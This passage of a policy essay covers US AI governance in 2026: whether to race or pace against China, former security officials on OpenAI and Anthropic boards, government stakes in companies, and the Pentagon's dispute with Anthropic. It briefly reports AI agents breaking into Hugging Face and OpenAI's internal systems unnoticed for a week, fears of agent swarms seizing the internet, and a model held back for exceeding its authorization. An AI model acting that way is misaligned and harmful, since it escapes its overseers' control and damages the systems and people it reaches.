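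Finally, Abiri denies that racing makes a country safer. Cheap models already help propagandists and hackers, and he argues that the remedies, such as labels showing an image's origin and liability for platforms, need legal backing. He fears that models will help people make biological weapons over the following years, and that companies will later deploy systems nobody can recall. He adds that developing the technology first would not keep it in democratic hands, since others could steal or copy it.

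In the table's terms, he claims that the damage from racing exceeds the advantage. He gives good reasons to think the damage is serious, but he never compares the two on a common scale. For the longest-term risks he relies partly on *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, which illustrates a danger but does not measure how large it is. Even if the United States regulated, China's racing would still cause some of the damage.

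Abiri does refute the conclusion that any rule loses the race, because some rules barely slow development. The assumptions still hold in a narrower form, since a rule strict enough to hold back the frontier does slow development, and nobody has shown that the advantage it gives up is smaller than the risk it removes. His title describes the lower-right cell of the table, where each government follows its own interest and both do badly. That shared harm does not give either government a reason to regulate alone. To provide one, he would have to show that racing hurts a country more than falling behind does.

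### How much time a lead can buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for the kind of restraint that requires sacrifice. In 2023 he had warned Congress that pausing would hand power to adversaries. He says his emphasis changed because AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed him what a swarm of more capable misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

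Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says pacing does not mean halting training. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent the time on safety.

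He accepts, however, that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than that lead, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

The limit is easy to work out. Measure progress in months of work at full speed, and suppose the leader is L months ahead. The rival continues at full speed, while the leader drops to a fraction r of it. Every month the gap shrinks by 1 − r, so the two draw level after L/(1 − r) months. With a lead of six months:

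| Leader's speed | Months until parity | Months of progress forgone by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 | 6 |
| Half | 12 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 24 | 6 |
| Nine-tenths | 60 | 6 |

The progress forgone is always L. A leader can spend its lead quickly or slowly, but it has only that much to spend.

Slowing down alone could not delay the arrival of models with the critical level of capability anywhere in the world by more than L, even if Americans did not mind losing the lead. The second row therefore does not represent a year of extra time. Suppose the leader is six months of full-speed work away from that level and the rival is twelve months away. At half speed, the leader gets there in twelve months, six months late and at the same time as the rival. If the leader slows further, the rival gets there first.

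Most estimates put the American lead in publicly released models at about four to nine months. A slowdown by the United States alone would therefore gain less than the year at the bottom of Amodei's range, unless the laboratories are much further ahead internally. Otherwise, gaining a full year would require the rival to slow down too, willingly or not.

Some of that may happen automatically, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, they can train on American models' answers, reuse methods that others have proved, and buy similar training data for less. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages.

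Suppose Chinese progress falls to three-quarters speed when American progress falls to half. The gap then closes by only a quarter of a month each month, so a six-month lead lasts 24 months. By the time China catches up, the United States has given up 12 months of progress, the low end of what Amodei wants. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, but the lead lasts longer whenever Chinese progress depends on American progress, and a rival that could only copy would never overtake.

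ChinaTalk expects that limiting American companies' compute, or their use of AI to automate research, would use up part of their lead but probably not all of it. Delaying public releases could even widen the true gap, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But release delays would not slow the development of models inside the labs, and Amodei is worried about what happens there.

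Theft can also erase a lead. If a rival steals the weights of the leader's best model, the lead falls to zero that day, however fast the leader is moving. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours a slowdown, thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights. A leader therefore needs good security to pace itself, and would need it even if it only wanted to race.

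The arithmetic also assumes that the two countries' full speeds are equal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this overlooks the main American advantage, AI compute, which he puts at nine times China's. (Segal's figures for May 2025 imply five times.) As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, and so advance faster. If China's top speed were 80 percent of America's, American developers could slow by a fifth indefinitely without losing any of their lead. The gap has been fairly steady since 2023, which suggests that the two countries have moved at similar speeds, though much of China's speed may come from copying. Parrack also says his case could fail, for example if export controls broke down, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

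If China agreed to slow as much as the United States, the American lead would not shrink, and the delay could last as long as the two governments wanted. They now have a forum to discuss this. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement a day later called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place or what it produced. A dialogue does not itself commit either government to slow down, and an actual limit would need a way to check compliance, which Amodei acknowledges is difficult.

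The measures he wants in the meantime may make such an agreement harder to reach. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against model theft, and action against companies that train on American models' answers without permission. The restrictions would give the United States more time if talks failed, but they would also give Beijing a reason to distrust the talks. The Global Times, a Chinese party newspaper, called his proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

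### How large a lead is large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, objects that no lead ever seems to be enough. People in Washington told her that the United States should first tighten export controls, so that it would be further ahead and more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. "Get ahead first" could then be used indefinitely as an argument against slowing down.

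Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Chinese models consistently trail by months on benchmarks, but people point to other supposed Chinese advantages. One is electricity, because China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian replies that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, and that a slowdown in America would not turn spare power into usable compute. Another is the return of researchers from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

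The size of a country's lead determines how long it can delay without falling behind. Against a rival at full speed, a one-year delay uses up a one-year lead. Amodei's limit would let the United States use the lead it has now, so his position is not simply to wait for a larger one. But he also writes that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". Delaying for safety would reduce that lead, so he would have to say how much of it he is willing to give up.

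Proposals for widening the gap usually include both holding China back and speeding up American AI. On Qian's account, only holding China back, for example with chip controls, can postpone the date at which an unrestrained China reaches the critical level. Faster American progress may bring that date closer if China copies the results, and it also brings American companies to that level sooner.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the United States must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. The answers would determine the 3 in the payoff table. Anthropic argues that leading democracies can shape the rules and norms for AI. That is a real benefit, but it does not settle whether a six-month lead is worth much more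 than a three-month one.

### Whether the argument persuades voters

American voters do not seem to share their president's priorities. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also says that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. He names no pollster and is campaigning for a slowdown, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The question as he gives it also does not mention China, and someone could accept slower progress in general but still oppose a slowdown that let China overtake the United States.

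The elections of November 2026 are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That question combines two issues, and someone angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on frontier models. Wiblin himself ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash. The president opposed binding AI rules and invoked China, and his party still lost, but it is impossible to tell from the results how many voters had considered the China argument and rejected it.

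Fear of China still sways Congress, but it also builds support for regulating American companies. After a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would reduce Nvidia's revenue.

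Rules on the AI developers themselves face a different obstacle because Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to join them. The race argument can therefore determine federal policy even if it doesn't persuade most voters, as long as the president and just over a third of either chamber accept it.

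## Former security officials on company boards, and government shareholdings

A government might gain a say over an AI company without passing new rules, through people on its board or through shares. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, is the obvious case to examine for board influence. He ran both the NSA and US Cyber Command, which directs American military cyber operations, until February 2024, and joined OpenAI's board that June.

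### Nakasone at OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) said it wanted Nakasone on its board to help protect its model weights, training supercomputers and customer data, and to help it use AI to detect cyberattacks. Fortune (2024) quotes the company as saying he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". Guarding the weights makes sense whether OpenAI was thinking of China or only of its own business. In Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*, Senator Mark Warner, who then led the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised both Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity and his realism about China.

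Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who exposed the agency's mass surveillance in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI again after it put a former NSA director on its board. Roytburg (2024) reports in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision* that he called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Snowden said a company could have only one reason for such an appointment but did not state it. His history suggests that he meant surveillance of users.

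Nakasone also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI changed the committee's membership and powers in September, according to its *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with Nakasone and two other outside directors as members. The committee, together with the full board, could now delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

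The committee's place in the company changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls a company called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had required concessions from OpenAI as a condition of the restructuring. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, one concession requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and another lets the committee require precautions up to halting a release.

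Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He said that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models he meant, or how Nakasone voted. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company's head of safety systems said the model had not met the bar for staying within its authorization, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

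Nakasone was still on the board and the committee in late June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). He also founded a national-security institute at Vanderbilt University, so he is a part-time director. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help the committee with oversight.

### What a director can do

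A board decides by majority vote, so one director cannot order anything alone. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a board with seven voting members. Two more people have joined since, which would make Nakasone one of nine.

A director's access to information may matter more than their vote. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets directors inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. A director can ask how capable the best unreleased model is, which outsiders cannot measure. Directors also owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and loyalty includes keeping its secrets. A director who passed OpenAI's plans to the NSA without permission would breach that duty. Nakasone must also keep the government's secrets for life, and the army could in principle recall him to active duty, but neither lets the government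 tell him how to vote.

The duty to consider only the mission is a partial barrier to state influence, because it forbids directors to serve a former employer. If the Pentagon wanted a model released early, a director would have to ask whether that served OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. But a director who sincerely thinks humanity is safer with America ahead of China could vote as the Pentagon wished and still comply fully with the duty, since the law cannot forbid directors to share a former employer's views.

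### Other appointments

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which sits between its shareholders and its board, can appoint a majority of the directors, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* explains. Anthropic designed the Trust to have five trustees and listed national security among their fields. In June 2025 the Trust appointed Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to Anthropic, he previously worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress, and served on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. As a trustee, he can help choose the directors who vote on a model release but does not vote on it himself.

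The trustees appointed since then come from outside the security services, so the Trust does not appear to be gradually filling with people from those services. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, when Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees own none of its shares and are independent of management and investors. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to put growing pressure on the Trust arrangement.

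In August 2025, Anthropic also set up an eleven-member national-security advisory council, which has no governing role. Its members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

Technology executives have also taken military posts. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four of them as part-time lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201: Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Shyam Sankar of Palantir; and Bob McGrew, who had earlier led research at OpenAI. Unlike retired generals on company boards, these officers must follow military orders while on duty, but the orders cover only their army work, not decisions at their companies.

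Paul Christiano, an experienced evaluator, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He has the closest government tie of anyone in this section because he also advises CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. The Foundation put him on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. At CAISI he will take no part in OpenAI matters or in any model evaluations, so the government loses some of his help.

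It is hard to see Christiano as the White House's representative, since Trump calls worries like his about AI a hoax. A day after he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano warned that AI could bring an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

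On 2 November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, as its senior counselor for national security modernization. He advises the company's leaders and helps its staff understand what security institutions need.

| Who | Role at the developer | Vote on a release? | Government tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakasone | OpenAI director, safety committee member | Yes | Former head of the NSA and Cyber Command |
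| Christiano | OpenAI Foundation director, safety committee member | On the committee, not on the company's board | Current adviser to CAISI |
| Driscoll | OpenAI adviser | No | Army secretary until 2026 |
| Fontaine | Anthropic trustee | No, but helps choose directors | Former White House and State Department official |
| Anthropic's council | Advisers | No | Former senators and senior officials |

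### Four things a former official could change

A former official could bring a company knowledge of security, access to people in power, or help in winning contracts. The official could also bring the state's influence into the company, as Snowden feared. Evidence for one of these effects is often not evidence for the others.

OpenAI's stated reason is **security expertise**, which is plausible because few people know more than an NSA director about how foreign intelligence services break into networks. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that measures of risk fell at American financial firms after they hired former regulators as executives. This offers some indirect support, since risk would be expected to fall if the regulators had brought useful knowledge. Research on boards is less encouraging. Julia Higgs and colleagues (2016) found that companies with a technology committee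 on the board reported more security breaches than companies without one, though the difference came mainly from newly formed committees. A committee may uncover breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed, or a company may set one up because it already has a problem.

OpenAI's security record since 2024 is mixed. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. According to Not For Private Gain, a week passed before OpenAI realized that its models were responsible. Nakasone specializes in defence against outside attackers, and these came from inside the company. The incident counts against the idea that an eminent director makes a laboratory secure, though it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would have been less secure without him.

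**Access to officials.** The best evidence that connections are valuable apart from knowledge comes from lobbying. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 percent on average and stayed lower for a long time. The lobbyists' knowledge hadn't changed, so clients had been paying partly for access to the senator.

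Driscoll's connections may help OpenAI at the White House but be of little use with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns to Ex-Army Secretary for Cybersecurity Counsel* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, notes that he was a law-school classmate of Vice President Vance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports that he left the army after months of tension with Hegseth.

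Anthropic's experience shows that access can achieve little when a company and the government disagree about something important. By early 2026 it had Fontaine as a trustee and a council with many former officials, but its talks with the Pentagon over the terms of military use still collapsed.

**Help with contracts.** The most relevant study of boards is by Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2013). They sorted large listed American companies by whether their directors had ties to the Republican or the Democratic Party. After Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 midterm election, companies with Republican ties received significantly more government contracts, and those with Democratic ties received fewer. Directors' expertise cannot easily explain the change, because an election does not make them more or less competent.

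In a 2009 paper, the same three economists found that the share prices of S&P 500 companies rose when the companies announced a politically connected director. After the 2000 presidential election, companies with Republican ties gained value, while those with Democratic ties lost value. Investors evidently expected to profit from the connections, though share prices don't show how. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser (2014) studied Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees from six administrations. They found that a company's share price rose when one of its executives joined the Pentagon and when it hired a former Pentagon official.

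Nakasone fits these studies imperfectly. He was a career officer who led the NSA under both Trump and Biden, so a change of party should affect the value of his connections less. His part in OpenAI's military work also seems smaller than his background might suggest. OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, five months before he joined. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, but a month later it gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, none of which had a former NSA director on its board.

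A 2017 law also barred officers of his rank from lobbying the Pentagon for two years after they left. The ban would have covered him until early 2026, about when OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified systems, so it does not rule out his help with that later deal. A simpler explanation for the deal is that the collapse of Anthropic's talks left the Pentagon needing another supplier, as Business Standard's *Why OpenAI has hired ex-US Army secretary Dan Driscoll for 'security' role* notes.

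Staff usually do more of the selling than directors do. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2021 that fourteen large defence contractors employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials from the Pentagon in 2019. ExecutiveBiz's *Larson Joins Arkenstone Defense Board* describes OpenAI's head of government business, Joseph Larson, as a former Pentagon AI official and a colonel in the Marine Corps Reserve.

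All of these studies measure what a company gains from the official. Snowden and others who fear a state takeover need evidence of what the government gains from the company, which none of the studies measures. The same relationship could just as well help OpenAI influence the government.

Snowden's own disclosures suggest that the NSA does not need a company director's help to conduct surveillance. The documents he leaked in 2013 described Prism, a programme through which the agency obtained users' communications from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Facebook. Prism relied on legal demands that the companies had to obey, whoever sat on their boards. If the government wants OpenAI's user data, such a demand is more dependable than a part-time director, who would need employees' help to hand any over.

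The influence of former officials on a board's judgement is harder to dismiss. Someone who has spent decades tracking foreign adversaries may see Chinese theft as the most urgent problem, where other directors would start with accidents or privacy. That would change what the board discusses without any request from the government. The change could be good for the company, and there would be almost no evidence of it.

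### Directors the government approves

The US government does insist on particular directors at foreign-owned defence contractors. A company needs a security clearance to do classified work, and it cannot keep one if its foreign owner could gain access to secrets or interfere with the work. One remedy, the special security agreement, applies when the owner effectively controls the company. The owner keeps its representatives on the board, but outside directors must outnumber them. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms maker, works under such an agreement.

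The company proposes the outside directors, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, must approve them. They must be American citizens living in the United States, have no earlier ties to the company or its owner, and need a clearance as high as the company's. They acknowledge in writing that the government is relying on them to protect national security. They sit with cleared executives on a government security committee, which protects classified and export-controlled information and monitors contacts with the foreign owner. The company reports to the agency every year on how well the agreement is working.

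A stricter remedy is the proxy agreement, under which the foreign owner gives nearly all its voting rights to agency-approved Americans with security clearances. The owner still receives the profits, but its consent is needed only for a few major decisions, such as selling the business.

Nakasone, by contrast, needed no agency's approval, and as a director he has no duty to report to one. The OpenAI Foundation could replace him on the company's board at any time. Even the outside directors at BAE's subsidiary are there to keep American secrets from a foreign owner, and the Pentagon does not tell them which products to develop or how fast. They are still an example of a formal security seat on a board. To create such a seat at the frontier developers, Washington would need a law, a contract or the companies' consent, and outsiders would probably notice. The White House Accord of September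 2026, which is voluntary, provides for a board committee.

### How to tell whether an appointment moved control

The most direct evidence of state influence would be a record of a decision. For example, it would be good evidence if the minutes of OpenAI's safety committee showed that management wanted to release a model, that officials had privately asked for a delay, and that the former official won the vote for a delay on the same grounds the officials had given. A delay alone would not be good evidence, because safety concerns could explain it, so Kolter's two delays don't show whether the state had any influence.

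The Pentagon contract could also help show whether Nakasone's appointment mattered. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say whether the safety committee reviewed the contract. If it didn't, Nakasone's seat on the committee cannot explain the contract's terms, though he could still have influenced them as a member of the full board. If management resisted a military demand and he persuaded the board to accept it, his appointment mattered a great deal.

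Comparing companies would help where board minutes stay secret. If developers regularly made more concessions to the government than their rivals did soon after appointing a former official, but not before, that would suggest influence. It would not be proof, because a company that has already decided to work with the military may appoint a general for that reason. A sudden departure would be more informative. If a director left because of illness and the company then withdrew its concessions, the director had probably caused them. There are only two developers and a handful of appointments to compare, too few to run this test properly yet.

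Written obligations would be much easier to detect. A right to nominate a director, approve a successor or receive board papers would give the government some control as soon as it took effect, even if officials never used it.

### Intel and the difference between shares and votes

The Trump administration already has a stake in a large technology company. In August 2025 Intel, the American chipmaker, agreed to sell the government 433.3 million shares, just under 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, or about $8.9 billion in all. The money came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, including $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

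The shares gave the government very little formal power. It received no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel stops owning a majority of its chip-manufacturing business. The warrant makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories but doesn't let the government block a sale.

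Trump could put pressure on Intel before the government owned any of its shares, because the company depended on federal money and goodwill. Two weeks before the deal for a government stake, he publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Tan met Trump at the White House and kept his job, and Intel soon agreed to the stake.

A government can also hold power over a company while owning almost none of it. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received one "golden share". It lets the president appoint one director and requires the government's consent before the company moves its headquarters or jobs abroad, or closes certain plants. China's government holds similar stakes in companies, called special management shares, which are tiny but can come with a board seat.

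### Proposals for the AI companies

The proposals for AI developers differ greatly in how much power they would give the state. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that companies above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a national fund. Every adult citizen would receive an annual payment in money and shares. If the fund and the citizens sold nothing, they would together own about 22 percent of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Distributing shares among more than 200 million adults would give the public a lot of wealth, but the government could vote as a bloc only with the shares the fund kept.

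The public "partnership" that Trump favoured in June 2026 could mean passive shares like those in Intel or a golden share like the one in US Steel. The type of share matters more than the percentage of the company the government would own.

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest, with a bill for a 50 percent public stake. At an ordinary company, half of the voting shares would in practice bring control, since some other shareholders never vote. The leading AI developers are not ordinary companies, though, and the same stake would have different effects at each:

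| Developer | Who chooses the board now | What half the ordinary shares would bring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints every director | No right to appoint any |
| Anthropic | The Trust can appoint a majority | At most a minority of seats |
| Google (Alphabet) and Meta | Shareholders, with founders holding ten-vote shares | Well under half the votes, at one vote per share |

A law to take control of OpenAI or Anthropic would have to change these arrangements as well as transfer shares. It might do so by giving the public's shares special voting rights or writing board seats into the statute. A stock market listing could also change these arrangements, and Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the board would survive one.

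A large public stake would also dilute the existing owners. For the public to own half of a company through newly issued shares, the company must issue as many shares as already exist, which halves everyone else's percentage. The OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent after the restructuring, a stake that would fall to 13 percent. The Foundation's shares already fund charitable work, so some of the money would move from one public purpose to another.

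### Rivalry or a share of the wealth

Neither Altman's proposal nor Sanders's depends on rivalry with China. Altman assumes that AI will move income from workers to the owners of companies and land, and he proposes making everyone an owner. Sanders starts from a similar concern about who gets rich.

The administration had two motives for the Intel deal. It wanted advanced chip factories on American soil, partly because most of the world's best chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Officials also argued that taxpayers should own something in return for their grants. The warrant serves the first motive by discouraging Intel from parting with its factories, while the shares are mainly a financial investment.

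The terms of a future government stake in an AI company would be better evidence of the government's motive than speeches about it. A government worried about China would want a veto over foreign buyers, guaranteed access for the armed forces, or control over who can obtain the model weights. It would need few shares for that, perhaps only one. A government that wanted to share the wealth would ask for a large holding and dividends, and would have little use for a veto over foreign buyers.

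A large financial stake could even make the government a more lenient supervisor. If delaying a model reduced its developer's value by $2 billion, a public fund owning 10 percent of the company would lose $200 million, and one owning 50 percent would lose $1 billion. Officials who wanted the fund to grow would have a reason to allow the release.

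## What the US government can compel through contracts and emergency powers

When the US government dislikes a supplier's terms, it has more options than a private customer, who can only buy elsewhere. It decides who may handle classified information, it can tell its other suppliers whose products to avoid, and it can use the Defense Production Act to require companies to fill its orders first. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to stop using Anthropic's products and also threatened to use the act against the company.

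### How buying becomes control

The Pentagon's direct payments are too small to give it much leverage over a leading developer. Anthropic's two-year 2025 contract was capped at $200 million, or an average of $100 million a year. The company said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, 140 times as much. Three competitors, including OpenAI, had contracts with the same cap. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so even the full $200 million in a single year would have been about 1 percent of it.

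The larger sums come from other customers who work for the government, including the many defence contractors that build Claude, Anthropic's model, into what they sell. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's favour by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records the company's estimate of its losses under a full ban. Anthropic expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue, at least ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing over the ban, but some of the damage was visible at once. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

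Security clearances also give the government leverage over AI companies. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects, took 18 months of vetting. Employees who work on such projects need personal clearances too, and judges have rarely second-guessed a refusal to grant one since the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

Contract terms set what the customer may do with the model, but on the Pentagon's systems Anthropic relies on the military to follow them. After Anthropic hands over a fixed copy of the model, it cannot see the military's requests, change the model or switch it off. It therefore has no technical way to enforce its usage policy there, and might never learn of a violation.

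### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, had looser rules than the commercial version and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

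In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

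Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation under two separate laws. Michael still sent Amodei new contract language on 4 March, with the comment "I think we are very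 close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's need for AI during a war than to one company's financial losses. The court upheld that designation 2–1 on 25 September.

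### Why the courts disagreed

The 2010 law before Judge Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system. Lin found no sign that Anthropic meant to sabotage anything. The government had dropped its claim that the company could secretly access deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was distrust, which officials had tied to Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and that they had not given it a fair chance to respond first.

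The D.C. Circuit was applying a 2018 law on federal supply chains. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority did not think it required a hostile motive. Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and in doubtful cases the judges would favour the government on national security. The majority pointed to Claude's refusal of some requests at one agency and to the government's claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. If a model refused to cooperate during a battle, people could die. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law also required malice.

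Each of those incidents is either minor or disputed. The refusals in Lin's record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael says an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

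The majority's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Every developer trains its models and supplies new versions, so if that is enough, much depends on which companies a defence secretary chooses to distrust.

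On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request, including the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. They argued that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and supplied the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing on the grounds that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

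At the start of December 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still stood and Anthropic was a banned supplier, yet some public-sector teams could use its models. On 20 November, a day after the company's shares began trading at a value of almost $2 trillion, Michael called its products "definitely" a supply-chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's government cloud.

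### Who should decide what is lawful

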